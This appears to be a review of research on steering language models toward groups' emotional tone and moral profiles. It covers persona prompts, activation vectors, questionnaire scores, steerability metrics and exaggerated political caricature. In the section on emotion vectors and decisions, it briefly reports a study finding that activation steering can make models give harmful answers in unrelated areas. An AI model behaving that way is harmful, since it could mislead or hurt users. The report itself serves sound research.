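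A group's tone also combines several emotions, and the vectors for them are not independent. The anger vector raised both anger and disgust and lowered joy, so it would probably bring the models' overly cheerful tweets about mask mandates closer to people's. But it raises disgust by a fixed amount for each step in anger, and matching the group's tone may require more or less disgust than that. Researchers could add a second vector to correct the balance, although earlier work cited by the German team found that several vectors can interfere with each other when added at once.

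Instead of choosing emotions one by one, researchers could compute a vector from the group's own writing. They would take the mean activation on conservatives' tweets and subtract the mean on other people's tweets about the same topics. The German team expects its method to work for any style that a suitable collection of texts can represent, and the same calculation can produce vectors for moral sentiments. Researchers could choose the steering strength using some of the topics, then test on the others whether the steered model reaches the partisan baseline. Nearly all the models with persona prompts failed to reach it.

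## Steering a model's moral profile

Researchers can measure a model's moral concerns by giving it a questionnaire that psychologists give to people, instead of classifying its writing. This avoids the classifier errors that make the moral sentiments in tweets hard to measure. But the concerns a model endorses on a questionnaire may differ from the ones it expresses when it writes.

### From thirty answers to five numbers

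The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant something is to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that children need to learn respect for authority. The Norwegian version uses a scale from 1 to 6. Adding up the six answers for each foundation gives five scores between 6 and 36, which form the respondent's moral profile. Norwegians average about 27 each for care and fairness, and 20 to 22 for loyalty, authority and purity.

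The first attempts to steer models' moral concerns used prompts. In *Moral Mimicry* (2022), Gabriel Simmons gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT models a liberal or conservative identity and asked them to justify moral judgements. He scored the answers with three dictionaries of moral vocabulary, a method that *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes. The models tended to use the moral language associated with the identity in the prompt.

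Abdulhai, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the questionnaire itself to several sizes of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They asked each question 50 times and scored the most common answer. This hides variation in a model's answers, since a model that answered 4 in 26 runs and 1 in the other 24 would score 4. The largest GPT-3 model's profile was closest to those of people. Prompts could also push the models toward particular foundations, and models given different moral prompts then made different decisions about donating money.

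### A Norwegian test of two methods

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, compared persona prompts with activation steering and measured both against responses from a 2021 web panel of 1,282 Norwegians. The data were collected for the researchers who validated the Norwegian questionnaire. Andersen and Dichas ran six open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on one computer, once per condition. The project seems to have begun as coursework at the University of Oslo, since the paper refers to a course brief.

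For each question, they averaged the digits from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each, instead of having the model write out an answer. A model that gives 4 a probability of 70 percent and 5 a probability of 30 percent scores 4.3. Repeating a run would give the same result, so one run per condition is less of a problem than it sounds. However, each result depends on a single wording of the prompt.

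The questionnaire also contains two control questions to catch inattentive respondents. An attentive person gives a low answer to one and a high answer to the other. Andersen and Dichas required a model to answer both correctly with a probability of at least 92.2 percent, the share of the Norwegian sample that did so. Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both models that specialise in Norwegian failed.

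The three models that failed had profiles close to the Norwegian average. They gave similar answers to every question, near the middle of the scale, which isn't far from people's average answers. Without the control questions, they would have seemed to be among the models in the study that best matched Norwegians.

### Mahalanobis distance

Andersen and Dichas measured how far a model's profile is from the average Norwegian's with the squared Mahalanobis distance. It counts a difference for less if people often differ from each other in the same way. If x is the model's profile, μ the average Norwegian profile and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the five scores vary among people and how they vary together, then

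d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If the five foundations were unrelated, d² would be the sum of their squared differences, each measured in standard deviations. But Norwegians who score high on loyalty usually score high on authority too, with a correlation of 0.67. Considering only these two foundations, a model one standard deviation above average on both has a d² of 1.2. A model one standard deviation above average on loyalty and one below on authority has a d² of 6.1, because few people score high on loyalty and low on authority.

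A low d² doesn't require a sensible moral profile. Someone who answers 4 to all 30 questions without reading them scores 24 on every foundation. That person's d² is about 2.0, calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and correlations.

### What the Norwegian persona achieved

The main persona prompt describes an adult Norwegian who was randomly selected for a survey on moral intuitions, lives in a Nordic welfare society and probably has a little more education than average. It doesn't include scores or name the foundations. The prompt brought all three attentive models closer to the Norwegian average.

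| Model | d² without persona | d² with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B (one scale order only) | 11.59 | 2.69 |

For comparison, individual Norwegian respondents have an average d² of 5, because each of the five dimensions contributes 1 on average. With the persona, all three models are therefore closer to the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is. If scores are normally distributed, only about 16 percent of Norwegians are closer to it than the steered Gemma 4. But Gemma 4 was already closer than most Norwegians before steering, so being as close as an ordinary individual is an easy test to pass.

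Estimating the average of the whole population is much harder, and the models do it badly. The average profile of n randomly chosen respondents has an expected d² of 5/n, which is 1.67 for three people and 0.5 for ten. Asking three random Norwegians would therefore usually give a better estimate of the national profile than asking any of the steered models. A single profile also can't show how much Norwegians differ from each other, which a simulated survey would need to reproduce.

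Andersen and Dichas call this persona neutral, but it describes the respondent's moral outlook as "moderate" and typical of Norwegians. Both Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B had scored too high on care and fairness, Gemma 4 by about 6 points on each. An instruction to be moderate could lower those scores even in a model with no information about Norway. The researchers also wrote a shorter persona without the "moderate" phrase, but they report distances only for the longer one. Testing a persona that describes a moderate Brazilian or Japanese respondent would show how much the nationality contributes.

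Reversing the answer scale changed the distance by more than the persona did for both Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B. In one run, 1 was the lowest rating, and in another it was the highest. Gemma 4's d² was 5.42 in the normal order and 2.80 in the reverse order, and Qwen3-14B's was 8.98 and 4.42. For these two models, the table gives the distance of the average of the two profiles. Qwen3-8B passed the attention check in the normal order but had only about a 30 percent chance of passing in the reverse order, so the table uses its normal-order result.

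Prompts that describe a moral outlook directly had larger effects. One persona cares deeply about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly, and another values loyalty, institutions and tradition. Andersen and Dichas measured the gap between the two personas' scores on care and fairness, then added the gap on the other three foundations. The total was 32.6 points for Gemma 4 and at least 20 for the two Qwen3 models, or about 10 to 16 points for each group of foundations. This shows that the models can follow a moral description, but it is weaker evidence about whether they know a population's morals, because the descriptions practically contain the answers.

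### A smaller distance after failed steering

For activation steering, Andersen and Dichas built each steering vector from a single pair of sentences. In one pair, the speaker of the first sentence is deeply loyal to family, group and country and would never let them down, while the speaker of the second betrays them without hesitation. The researchers multiplied the difference between the two sentences' activations by 5, then added it at layer 15 of every model to steer toward loyalty or subtracted it to steer toward betrayal.

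In the Qwen3 models, this vector almost erased the differences between foundations. Steering toward loyalty left all five scores within 0.13 points of each other. Two other vectors, one for care and fairness and one for the other three foundations, lowered Qwen3-14B's scores close to the bottom of the scale and raised its d² from 9.0 to 31.5 and 38.4.

Gemma 4 retained more of its profile. The table shows its scores in the normal scale order.

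| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Average Norwegian | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Steering toward loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it raised the authority score by 8.4. Steering toward betrayal, which should have lowered loyalty, raised it by 1 point. Even so, d² fell by almost two thirds, to below the persona's 2.05, though the persona's figure averages both scale orders.

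The distance fell because Gemma 4's scores on care and fairness, where it had been furthest from Norwegians, each dropped by about 5 points. On loyalty, authority and purity, the model moved further from the Norwegian average. The gap between its highest and lowest scores shrank from 12.6 points to 4.7. Since a flat profile can have a d² of about 2, the improvement looks more like a loss of moral distinctions than a step toward Norwegian values. Andersen and Dichas report the attention check for the persona runs but not for these runs, so we don't know whether Gemma 4 was still responding to the content of the questions.

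The care and fairness vector also had an unintended effect. It lowered Gemma 4's care score from 34.7 to 28.6 and raised its loyalty score to 30.7. Care was already near the maximum of 36, so it had little room to rise, but that doesn't explain a fall of about 6 points.

### Vectors from many vignettes

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, had much more success with activation steering. They tested seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, they used more than 200 one-sentence vignettes, such as someone mocking a stranger's clothes on a bus. GPT-5-mini wrote most of these based on an established set, and people reviewed them. The researchers computed each foundation's steering vector by comparing the model's activations on that foundation's vignettes with its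 activations on vignettes about ordinary social norms.

They then steered each model and gave it MFQ-2, a revised version of the questionnaire, scoring answers by their probabilities as Andersen and Dichas did. They steered in both directions, at strengths up to 20 percent of the typical length of a layer's activations. They chose a layer for each combination of model and foundation, and in 68 of the 70 combinations they found one where the score for the intended foundation rose roughly linearly with steering strength.

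This is good evidence that steering can work, but the number 68 overstates how reliably it does. The researchers chose the layer where scores rose most steeply on the same questionnaire they used to report the effect. Most models have dozens of layers, so even an irrelevant vector might raise a score at one of them. The straight lines are also unsurprising, because small enough changes tend to have nearly proportional effects. The useful comparison is with random vectors, each also applied at its best layer.

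Some foundations also responded much less than others. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same amount of steering raised loyalty by about a third as much as care, and authority by less than a fifth as much. Yu and colleagues suggest that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes obedience and loyalty part of what it treats as normal. Subtracting the activations for social norms would then remove much of the signal for these two foundations. In support of this, they found that authority became almost six times as responsive when they steered with narrower features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

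### Unintended shifts and lost ability

Andersen and Dichas report all five foundation scores, so they could see that steering Gemma 4 toward loyalty affected authority even more. Yu and colleagues report only the score for the foundation they were steering, so a vector that raised all five scores equally would look as successful in their results as one that raised only care.

Their analysis of activations suggests that such side effects are likely at least for loyalty and authority. They took Reddit posts that people had labeled for moral content and tested how well the models' activations separated posts about one foundation from posts about another. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, purity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, but loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and authority were never more than 0.27 apart in any of the 14 models. A vector that raises one will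 probably raise the other, as it did in Gemma 4.

Some of the other relationships differ from those among the Norwegian respondents. People who score high on fairness tend to score high on care, while fairness and authority are almost unrelated. In 12 of the 14 models, however, fairness was closer to authority than to care. This doesn't prove that the models represent fairness incorrectly, because correlations between people's scores aren't directly comparable to distances between activations. But if the pattern affects steering, steering toward fairness could raise authority in a way that is unusual among people, which would greatly increase the Mahalanobis distance.

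To check whether steering reduced the models' general abilities, Yu and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. At strengths of up to 20 percent, accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. At 40 percent, the losses reached 4.65 points for base Mistral 7B and 5.20 for base Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy hardly changed for most instruction-tuned models. Steering with the sparse features reduced accuracy more in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by about 3.4 points at a strength of 20 percent.

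One of the stable results is misleading, because the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B answered only 26.45 percent of the exam questions correctly before any steering. Guessing would give 25 percent, so its accuracy couldn't fall much further. The base version of the same model scored about 76 percent, so the low score probably reflects the scoring method, which reads the probabilities of the answer letters, rather than a lack of knowledge. The researchers scored the moral questionnaire in a similar way, so the instruction-tuned model's moral scores may not mean much either. Both of the combinations in which no layer met the researchers' criteria also involved this model.

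### Why both results can be right

In Andersen and Dichas's care and fairness pair, the opposite sentence just negates the original ("I don't care about vulnerable people or about fairness"), so the vector also captures the difference between affirming and denying something. That could change every answer on a questionnaire that asks for agreement. Averaging over hundreds of differently worded vignettes cancels out many such incidental differences.

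The steering strength may matter just as much. Andersen and Dichas multiplied their vector by 5 without relating it to the length of the activations. If the two sentences' activations differ by only a tenth of the usual length, the added vector would be half as long as the activation. Yu and colleagues stopped at a fifth. Andersen and Dichas also tried strengths of 10, 15 and 20, which flattened the answers further, but nothing below 5. They tried these higher strengths only on the 7-billion-parameter Norwegian model, which had failed the attention check.

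Layer 15 was probably a poor choice for some models too. For their exam tests, Yu and colleagues selected layer 3 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) found a similar variation for ethical theories such as utilitarianism, which were easiest to detect at layer 63 in a Llama model and at layer 17 in a Qwen model of about the same size.

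No one has isolated any of these explanations, and the two studies also used different models and gave the questionnaire in different languages. They had different aims as well. Yu and colleagues show that steering can move a chosen score in the intended direction, but they do not compare the steered profiles with any group of people. Their results therefore don't establish that a vector can bring a model closer to Norwegians or any other group.

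### Whether the questionnaire measures anything in a model

A more basic objection is that a questionnaire designed for people may not measure any stable property of a model. A model will answer every question, so researchers can always compute a total score. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, argue that such scores can create an illusion of humanlike traits.

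Peereboom and colleagues used factor analysis, which checks whether the answers to a questionnaire form groups that tend to go together. For example, people who say they make the first move in social situations usually also say they make friends quickly, so psychologists attribute both answers to extraversion. The researchers gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4.

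People's answers to the main questionnaire mostly formed the expected groups, although the standard six-trait model fit them only moderately well. The same analysis produced no usable result for GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4. It was impossible for the newer GPT-4, which gave the same answer every time to some questions. On the other questionnaire, about traits such as sadism, the models' answers had too little in common for a factor analysis. The researchers conclude that the traits may not exist in the models.

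This may be too strong. The groups found in people reflect differences between individuals, whereas each model's 400 sets of answers came from the same model with the same instructions and differed mainly by chance. If one person answered the questionnaire 400 times with no memory of earlier attempts, her answers would vary too, but not necessarily in the ways that extroverts differ from introverts. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear whether a model is more like a population or an individual, and they assume a population. Giving the model several hundred different personas would be a fairer test of that assumption. The study also tested personality rather than morality, on models that are now old.

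The Norwegian study gives more direct grounds for doubt. A stable moral outlook shouldn't depend on whether 1 means "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", yet reversing the scale roughly halved d² for two models. With the reversed scale, the persona raised Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the attention check from about 30 to 98 percent. Andersen and Dichas see this as an example of the problem Peereboom and colleagues describe, since the model answered the questions properly only once it had a role to play. A simpler explanation may be that the persona prompt says the respondent answers "honestly and attentively".

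Yu and colleagues, however, found some evidence that the vectors affect more than the answers to one set of questions. They chose the layer using only the moral questionnaire, steered the models from authority toward care, and then gave them a separate questionnaire about values, based on a different psychological theory. People who put more weight on care and less on authority tend to value the welfare of others more and tradition less. The models' answers moved in the expected direction in 76 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

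The shifts were small, however. The largest was about a quarter of a point on the rating scale, at the maximum steering strength. Several of the measures also overlap, so the cases are not independent. When the researchers asked the models to place themselves between liberal and conservative, only 4 of the 14 moved in the expected direction, and several instruction-tuned models didn't move at all. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) studies the same connection by prompting models with moral values and observing where they then stand politically.

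How much the objection matters depends on what someone wants from the steered model. A model used to predict how Norwegians would fill in this questionnaire only has to match their answers, and doesn't need a moral outlook behind them. If the model is meant to write tweets or speeches with a group's moral emphasis, the profile it shows on the questionnaire must also appear in its writing. Neither Andersen and Dichas nor Yu and colleagues tested whether it does, because they only had their steered models choose among fixed answers.

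## Exaggeration, stereotype and side effects

Steering can undershoot, changing a text's tone too little, or overshoot, changing it too much. It can also have side effects, which are unintended changes to other features of the text. The alignment score that He and colleagues use doesn't distinguish between these errors. A model that is too calm can be as far from a group's tone as one that is too furious, although the first needs stronger steering and the second weaker.

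### A formula for each error

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat a text as a point whose coordinates are its attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the text the user wants and ẑ the text the model writes. The steering error is the straight-line distance between ẑ and z*. It has one part along the requested direction, from z₀ to z*, and another at right angles to it:

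miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / (distance from z₀ to z*)

orthogonality = (error at right angles to it) / (distance from z₀ to ẑ).

Miscalibration measures undershoot and overshoot as a share of the change the user asked for. Orthogonality measures side effects as a share of the change the model made. A perfect result scores 0 on both.

For example, a letter to the council scores 0.2 for anger and 0.5 for formality. Its writer asks a model to raise the anger to 0.6 and leave the formality unchanged.

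| Result | Anger | Formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undershoot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Overshoot | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Side effect | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Undershoot and side effect | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Letter copied unchanged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

The miscalibration score ignores the sign of the error, so an undershoot and an overshoot of the same size get the same score. Correcting the steering also requires knowing the sign. A model can also avoid all side effects by not responding to the steering at all.

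The same formulas work for a group's tone. In the earlier invented example with anger, optimism and fear, the steered model lies exactly halfway between the default model and the target group. Its miscalibration is 0.5 and its orthogonality is 0, so its only error is undershoot.

### What prompting and training corrected

Chang and colleagues tested reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length rather than emotions. Simple formulas can measure all four attributes without a classifier. The researchers had models rewrite 64 texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels, with 32 different goals for each. Each goal specified changes to three attributes and none to the fourth.

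Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects hardly improved with size. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, scored 0.718. At that score, the unwanted part of a change is slightly larger than the part along the requested direction (0.718 against 0.696, by Pythagoras' theorem).

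Errors at right angles to the request include changing the requested attributes in the wrong proportions, as well as changing an attribute that should have stayed the same. For example, a user might ask for much more formality and slightly more length, and the model might make the text slightly more formal and much longer. For a group's tone, this would correspond to getting the mix of emotions wrong.

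Some attributes also tended to change together. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when they asked it to raise or lower both attributes, and 0.535 when they asked it to raise one and lower the other. Anger and disgust may be linked similarly, since the German team's anger vector raised both.

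Better prompts mainly improved calibration. Making the instructions more specific and dropping the usual warning not to change anything else lowered Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but large side effects remained under every prompt. Having the same model write four versions and keeping the one with the smallest error worked better than a single attempt by any other model, including GPT-4.1 (a median error of 0.404 against 0.429). Beyond four versions, each doubling reduced the error by at most 0.031.

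Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This test was simpler because it covered only reading difficulty and formality, and the model had to change only one of them. The table gives averages.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 versions, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
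| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training greatly improved calibration but did not reduce side effects. The untrained model had an unfair advantage on side effects, though, because it copied the text unchanged in 13 percent of cases, which the trained model never did.

The researchers also report that training helped the model control reading difficulty and formality independently. Before training, the orthogonality score (lower is better) was 0.330 for requests that moved the two attributes in opposite directions and 0.216 for the easier requests that moved them together. Training shrank this gap from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because the score for the easier requests worsened to 0.322, while the score for the harder ones improved only to 0.317.

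### Overshooting real users

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* provides the clearest evidence of overshoot in political writing. The researchers had six models reply to the same tweets as 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. One version of the prompt gave only a number for the user's political leaning, and the other gave the user's name, bio and 30 of their tweets, but no leaning.

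With only the number, the models often failed to match the user's politics. When DeepSeek wrote as a Republican, about 45 percent of its replies took the Republican side, compared with 95 percent when it had the tweets. The higher figure is probably too consistent, because the researchers counted users as Republican even if most of their tweets were neutral, such as someone with 15 pro-Republican tweets and 35 neutral ones. For neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 percent with the number to 13 percent with the tweets.

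Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rated the toxicity of each reply, and those scoring above 0.6 out of 1 counted as toxic. About 5 percent of the users' own replies were toxic. All six models produced few toxic replies when given only the political leaning. They produced more when given the tweets, and the two Google models exceeded 5 percent.

The researchers also ranked each generated reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a model imitated a user perfectly, its replies would be spread evenly over the ranks, with half more toxic than the user's median tweet and about 3 percent more toxic than all 30. For most of the models, the typical reply ranked above the median. Google's models also had a sharp peak at the top rank, so many of their replies were at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt.

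The Mistral models' replies clustered around a middle rank. A model can therefore be more toxic than a user's typical tweet and still write too few very hostile ones. One weakness of the ranking is that people may be ruder in replies to political tweets than in their tweets generally. Ranking the users' real replies the same way would show how much of the overshoot this explains.

The models also exaggerated style. About 13 percent of the users' tweets contained an emoji and 4 percent a hashtag, while over 49 percent of Mistral's replies contained them when it was given the user's tweets. The rainbow emoji, which people associate with progressive views, was almost 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones.

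The researchers attribute the exaggeration to how models are trained rather than to their own prompts, but they used only one prompt for each condition. The prompt with the tweets stated that the bio reflected the user's ideology and asked for a reply "according to your profile", which could lead a model to express that ideology in every reply.

### Caricatures of political groups

*CoMPosT* (2023), a method for detecting caricature in simulations of people, defines caricature as exaggerating the features that distinguish the subject from others. A persona that has all conservatives post flags and slogans is a caricature, because some conservatives do post these more than other people. A simulation can also be inaccurate without being a caricature, as when a persona makes all conservatives sound like cheerful health officials.

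Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models exaggerate the differences between American parties. They had six models predict each party's answers to survey questions, then compared the predictions with the answers of real Democrats and Republicans. If R and D are the two groups' average answers, with R the higher one, the prediction for Republicans is

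predicted R = R + γ × (R − D).

An accurate prediction has a γ of 0. With a γ of 0.5, the model overshoots the Republicans' answer by half of the real difference between the parties. If it overshoots the Democrats' answer by the same amount in the opposite direction, the predicted difference is twice the real one.

On ten policy questions, the models' γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. People who answered the same prediction questions also exaggerated, but less, with a γ of 0.44. Some of this exaggeration may not be error, because the real Democrats and Republicans placed themselves on the scale, while the models placed "the Democratic Party", and a party's programme can be more extreme than its average voter. Comparing the models' predictions with people's is fairer because the models and the people answered the same question.

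The evidence on moral differences is weaker. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, γ ranged from 0.02 for Llama 2 70B to 0.90 for Qwen2.5 72B, except for Llama 3 8B, which understated the differences (γ = −0.33). Most models exaggerated Republicans' concern for loyalty and authority but were fairly accurate about harm and purity. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found that GPT-3, when writing as a conservative, gave fairness less weight than real conservatives do. Jeoung and colleagues had no human predictions for the moral questions, so it's unclear whether models exaggerate moral differences more than people do.

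*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) suggests that too much detail in a persona can cause the exaggeration. GPT-4o-mini rated the two political parties on a feeling thermometer, a survey scale for how warmly someone feels about a group. With full persona descriptions, it rated the parties further apart than real voters did. Removing only the description of partisan hostility brought the gap down to the real value, and removing more made it too small. Perhaps the model already infers some hostility from a person's party, so describing that hostility counts it twice.

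Exaggerated differences between groups often come with too little variety within them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated American publics are more polarized than real ones, but vary less within each party. Making the answers more random did not fix this, but giving the personas in each party stable individual differences helped.

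A model can also overstate the emotional difference between two groups even when it expresses too little emotion for both. In the earlier invented example of party labels, the model produces too few angry tweets for both liberals and conservatives, yet the difference between the two groups is 15 angry tweets in 100, when the real difference is 10. The real models that sounded too cheerful about masks, but more negative with a conservative label, could have made both errors.

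### Emotion vectors and political answers

Steering a model's emotions can change what it says about policy. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three models with emotion vectors and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire for German voters. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that users agree, disagree or remain neutral on statements such as "The EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes", and that the site then ranks the parties by how well their official positions match the answers.

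In Mistral 7B, vectors for positive emotions moved answers to the political left and vectors for negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias affects concrete policy questions rather than partisan identity.

A simpler explanation is that a ranking can stay the same even when some answers change. If a model agrees with one party on 28 statements and with the next on 20, three answers could switch from the first party's position to the second's without changing the order, since the counts would then be 25 and 23. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that steering didn't change the model's political positions.

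The effect on answers appeared in only one of the three models. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were fixed on 89 percent of the statements and Gemma 2 9B's on 95 percent, so steering had little room to change them. The researchers also made a vector for the contrast between rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning. In Mistral it shifted answers to moral dilemmas as intended, but not answers to political questions. In Gemma it changed neither.

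If Mistral's pattern holds in free text, adding a negative emotion to correct a model's excessive cheerfulness could also push its policy positions to the right. The model might then match a group's emotions better but its opinions less well.

### Decisions under emotion vectors

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, studied how emotion vectors affect models' choices. They tested 23 models with at most 4 billion parameters in games that economists use to study cooperation and conflict. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

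The researchers measured how far each vector moved a model's decisions, as a share of the possible range. They also gave each shift a sign, positive if it matched the direction psychological research predicts for people and negative if it went the opposite way. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the average shift, ignoring sign, ranged from 0.085 to 0.373. The average signed shift was between about 0 and 0.074, so most of the movement did not follow the pattern predicted for people.

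Random vectors moved the decisions about as much as emotion vectors did, with average shifts within about 0.01 of each other for every model. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the model's activations at all, rather than from any emotion. The signed shift is better evidence of an emotional effect, because it stayed within 0.005 of zero under random vectors.

Models followed the human pattern most closely when deciding whether to accept or reject an offer in the ultimatum game, where Zamba2 2.7B had a signed shift of 0.332. Gemma 3 4B did not follow it. Its decisions moved by 0.228 on average, but its signed shift was only 0.001. Lin and colleagues also report that some models reversed the human pattern in a bidding game, but their examples are shifts of 0.015 or less, which are too small to establish a reversal.

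It's also doubtful how well the vectors induced the intended emotions. To check, the researchers steered Qwen2.5 models at one layer at a time and had them choose a label for their current emotional state. At a strength of 1, the anger vector made "anger" the most likely label at 20 of 88 layers, the happiness vector succeeded at 3, and the other four vectors succeeded at none. In the games, they used strengths between 0.6 and 1.5 but steered a third of the layers at once, which should have a larger effect.

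Activation steering can also have more dangerous side effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can make models give harmful answers in many unrelated areas. The paper uses "misalignment" to mean harmful behaviour, not a mismatch in tone.

### The right average from the wrong posts

In the earlier example of letters about a library closure, a model matched the average anger by spreading it too evenly. A model can also match the average with a few extreme posts. Suppose the group and the model each write 100 posts, and each post has an anger score from 0 to 1.

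| Writer | Posts scoring 0 | Posts scoring 0.4 | Posts scoring 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Steered model | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 |

Half of the group's posts are mildly angry, while the model's posts are mostly calm and occasionally furious. If we sort both sets by anger and compare them in order, the first 50 pairs match, the model is 0.4 too low in the next 30, and it is 0.6 too high in the last 20. The two sets have the same average anger because the undershoot and overshoot cancel, but the average absolute difference between pairs is 0.24. This is the Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues used for opinions.

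This model fails to match the group by the standard of the strongest claim about steering. A single change in steering strength may not help, since weaker steering could make the 20 furious posts less angry but would not make the 80 calm ones angrier.

The mismatch can also differ between kinds of posts. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 simulations of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, with 30 one-month samples from the real forum. Average toxicity was somewhat higher in the simulations (0.143) than on Voat (0.119). The simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones (0.116 against 0.031), but the simulated comments were milder than real comments (0.161 against about 0.2). Making all the simulated text less toxic would have brought the average closer to Voat's but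 made the comments even less realistic.

A simulation that produces a few extreme posts may still be accurate, because a real group's anger may also be concentrated in a few members. On Voat, the most active 1 percent of users typically wrote 30.4 percent of the opening posts, compared with 5.1 percent in the simulations. If a forum's most prolific members are also its angriest, a model that spreads the same anger evenly across its personas would match the anger in the posts but misrepresent how it is distributed among users. Researchers would notice this only if they compared anger per user as well as per post.

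## Why a gap remains after steering

A steered model can match a group's average tone even if few of its texts resemble anything a member of the group would write. The most plausible explanation has four premises:

1. A persona prompt doesn't change the model. It selects among ways of writing that the model already has.
2. Post-training, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one, has made those ways of writing fewer and more positive.
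3. A short label such as "conservative" carries little information about the group's actual mix of feelings.
4. A group is a mixture of people reacting to particular events, and the prompt usually leaves out both the people and the events.

If all this is true, a persona prompt will shift the model's typical text toward the group's without reproducing the group's variety. No one seems to have tested the whole argument on affect, and most of the evidence for its premises concerns opinions or the meaning of texts.

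### A town with two moods

Suppose half the residents of a town write bitter letters about their library closing (tone −1), and the other half write letters welcoming the savings (tone +1). A steered model writes every letter with a tone of 0. The average tone is 0 in both cases, but no resident writes a letter with that tone. If we treat the three tones as categories, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the residents' letters and the model's is 1, the maximum, and the alignment score is 0.

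Having a bitter persona write half the letters and a pleased persona write the other half would fix this if both personas were accurate. If the personas are too mild and their letters score −0.4 and +0.4, the average is still 0, but every letter is 0.6 away from where it should be.

We also have to know which traits separate the bitter residents from the pleased ones. Suppose we use an older and a younger persona instead, for two age groups of equal size, and 70 percent of older residents and 60 percent of younger ones are bitter. If the model always gives a persona the more common mood of its age group, it will write only bitter letters, although 35 percent of the town is pleased. Adding personas helps only if the people each one represents feel much the same, or if the model varies its answers within a persona.

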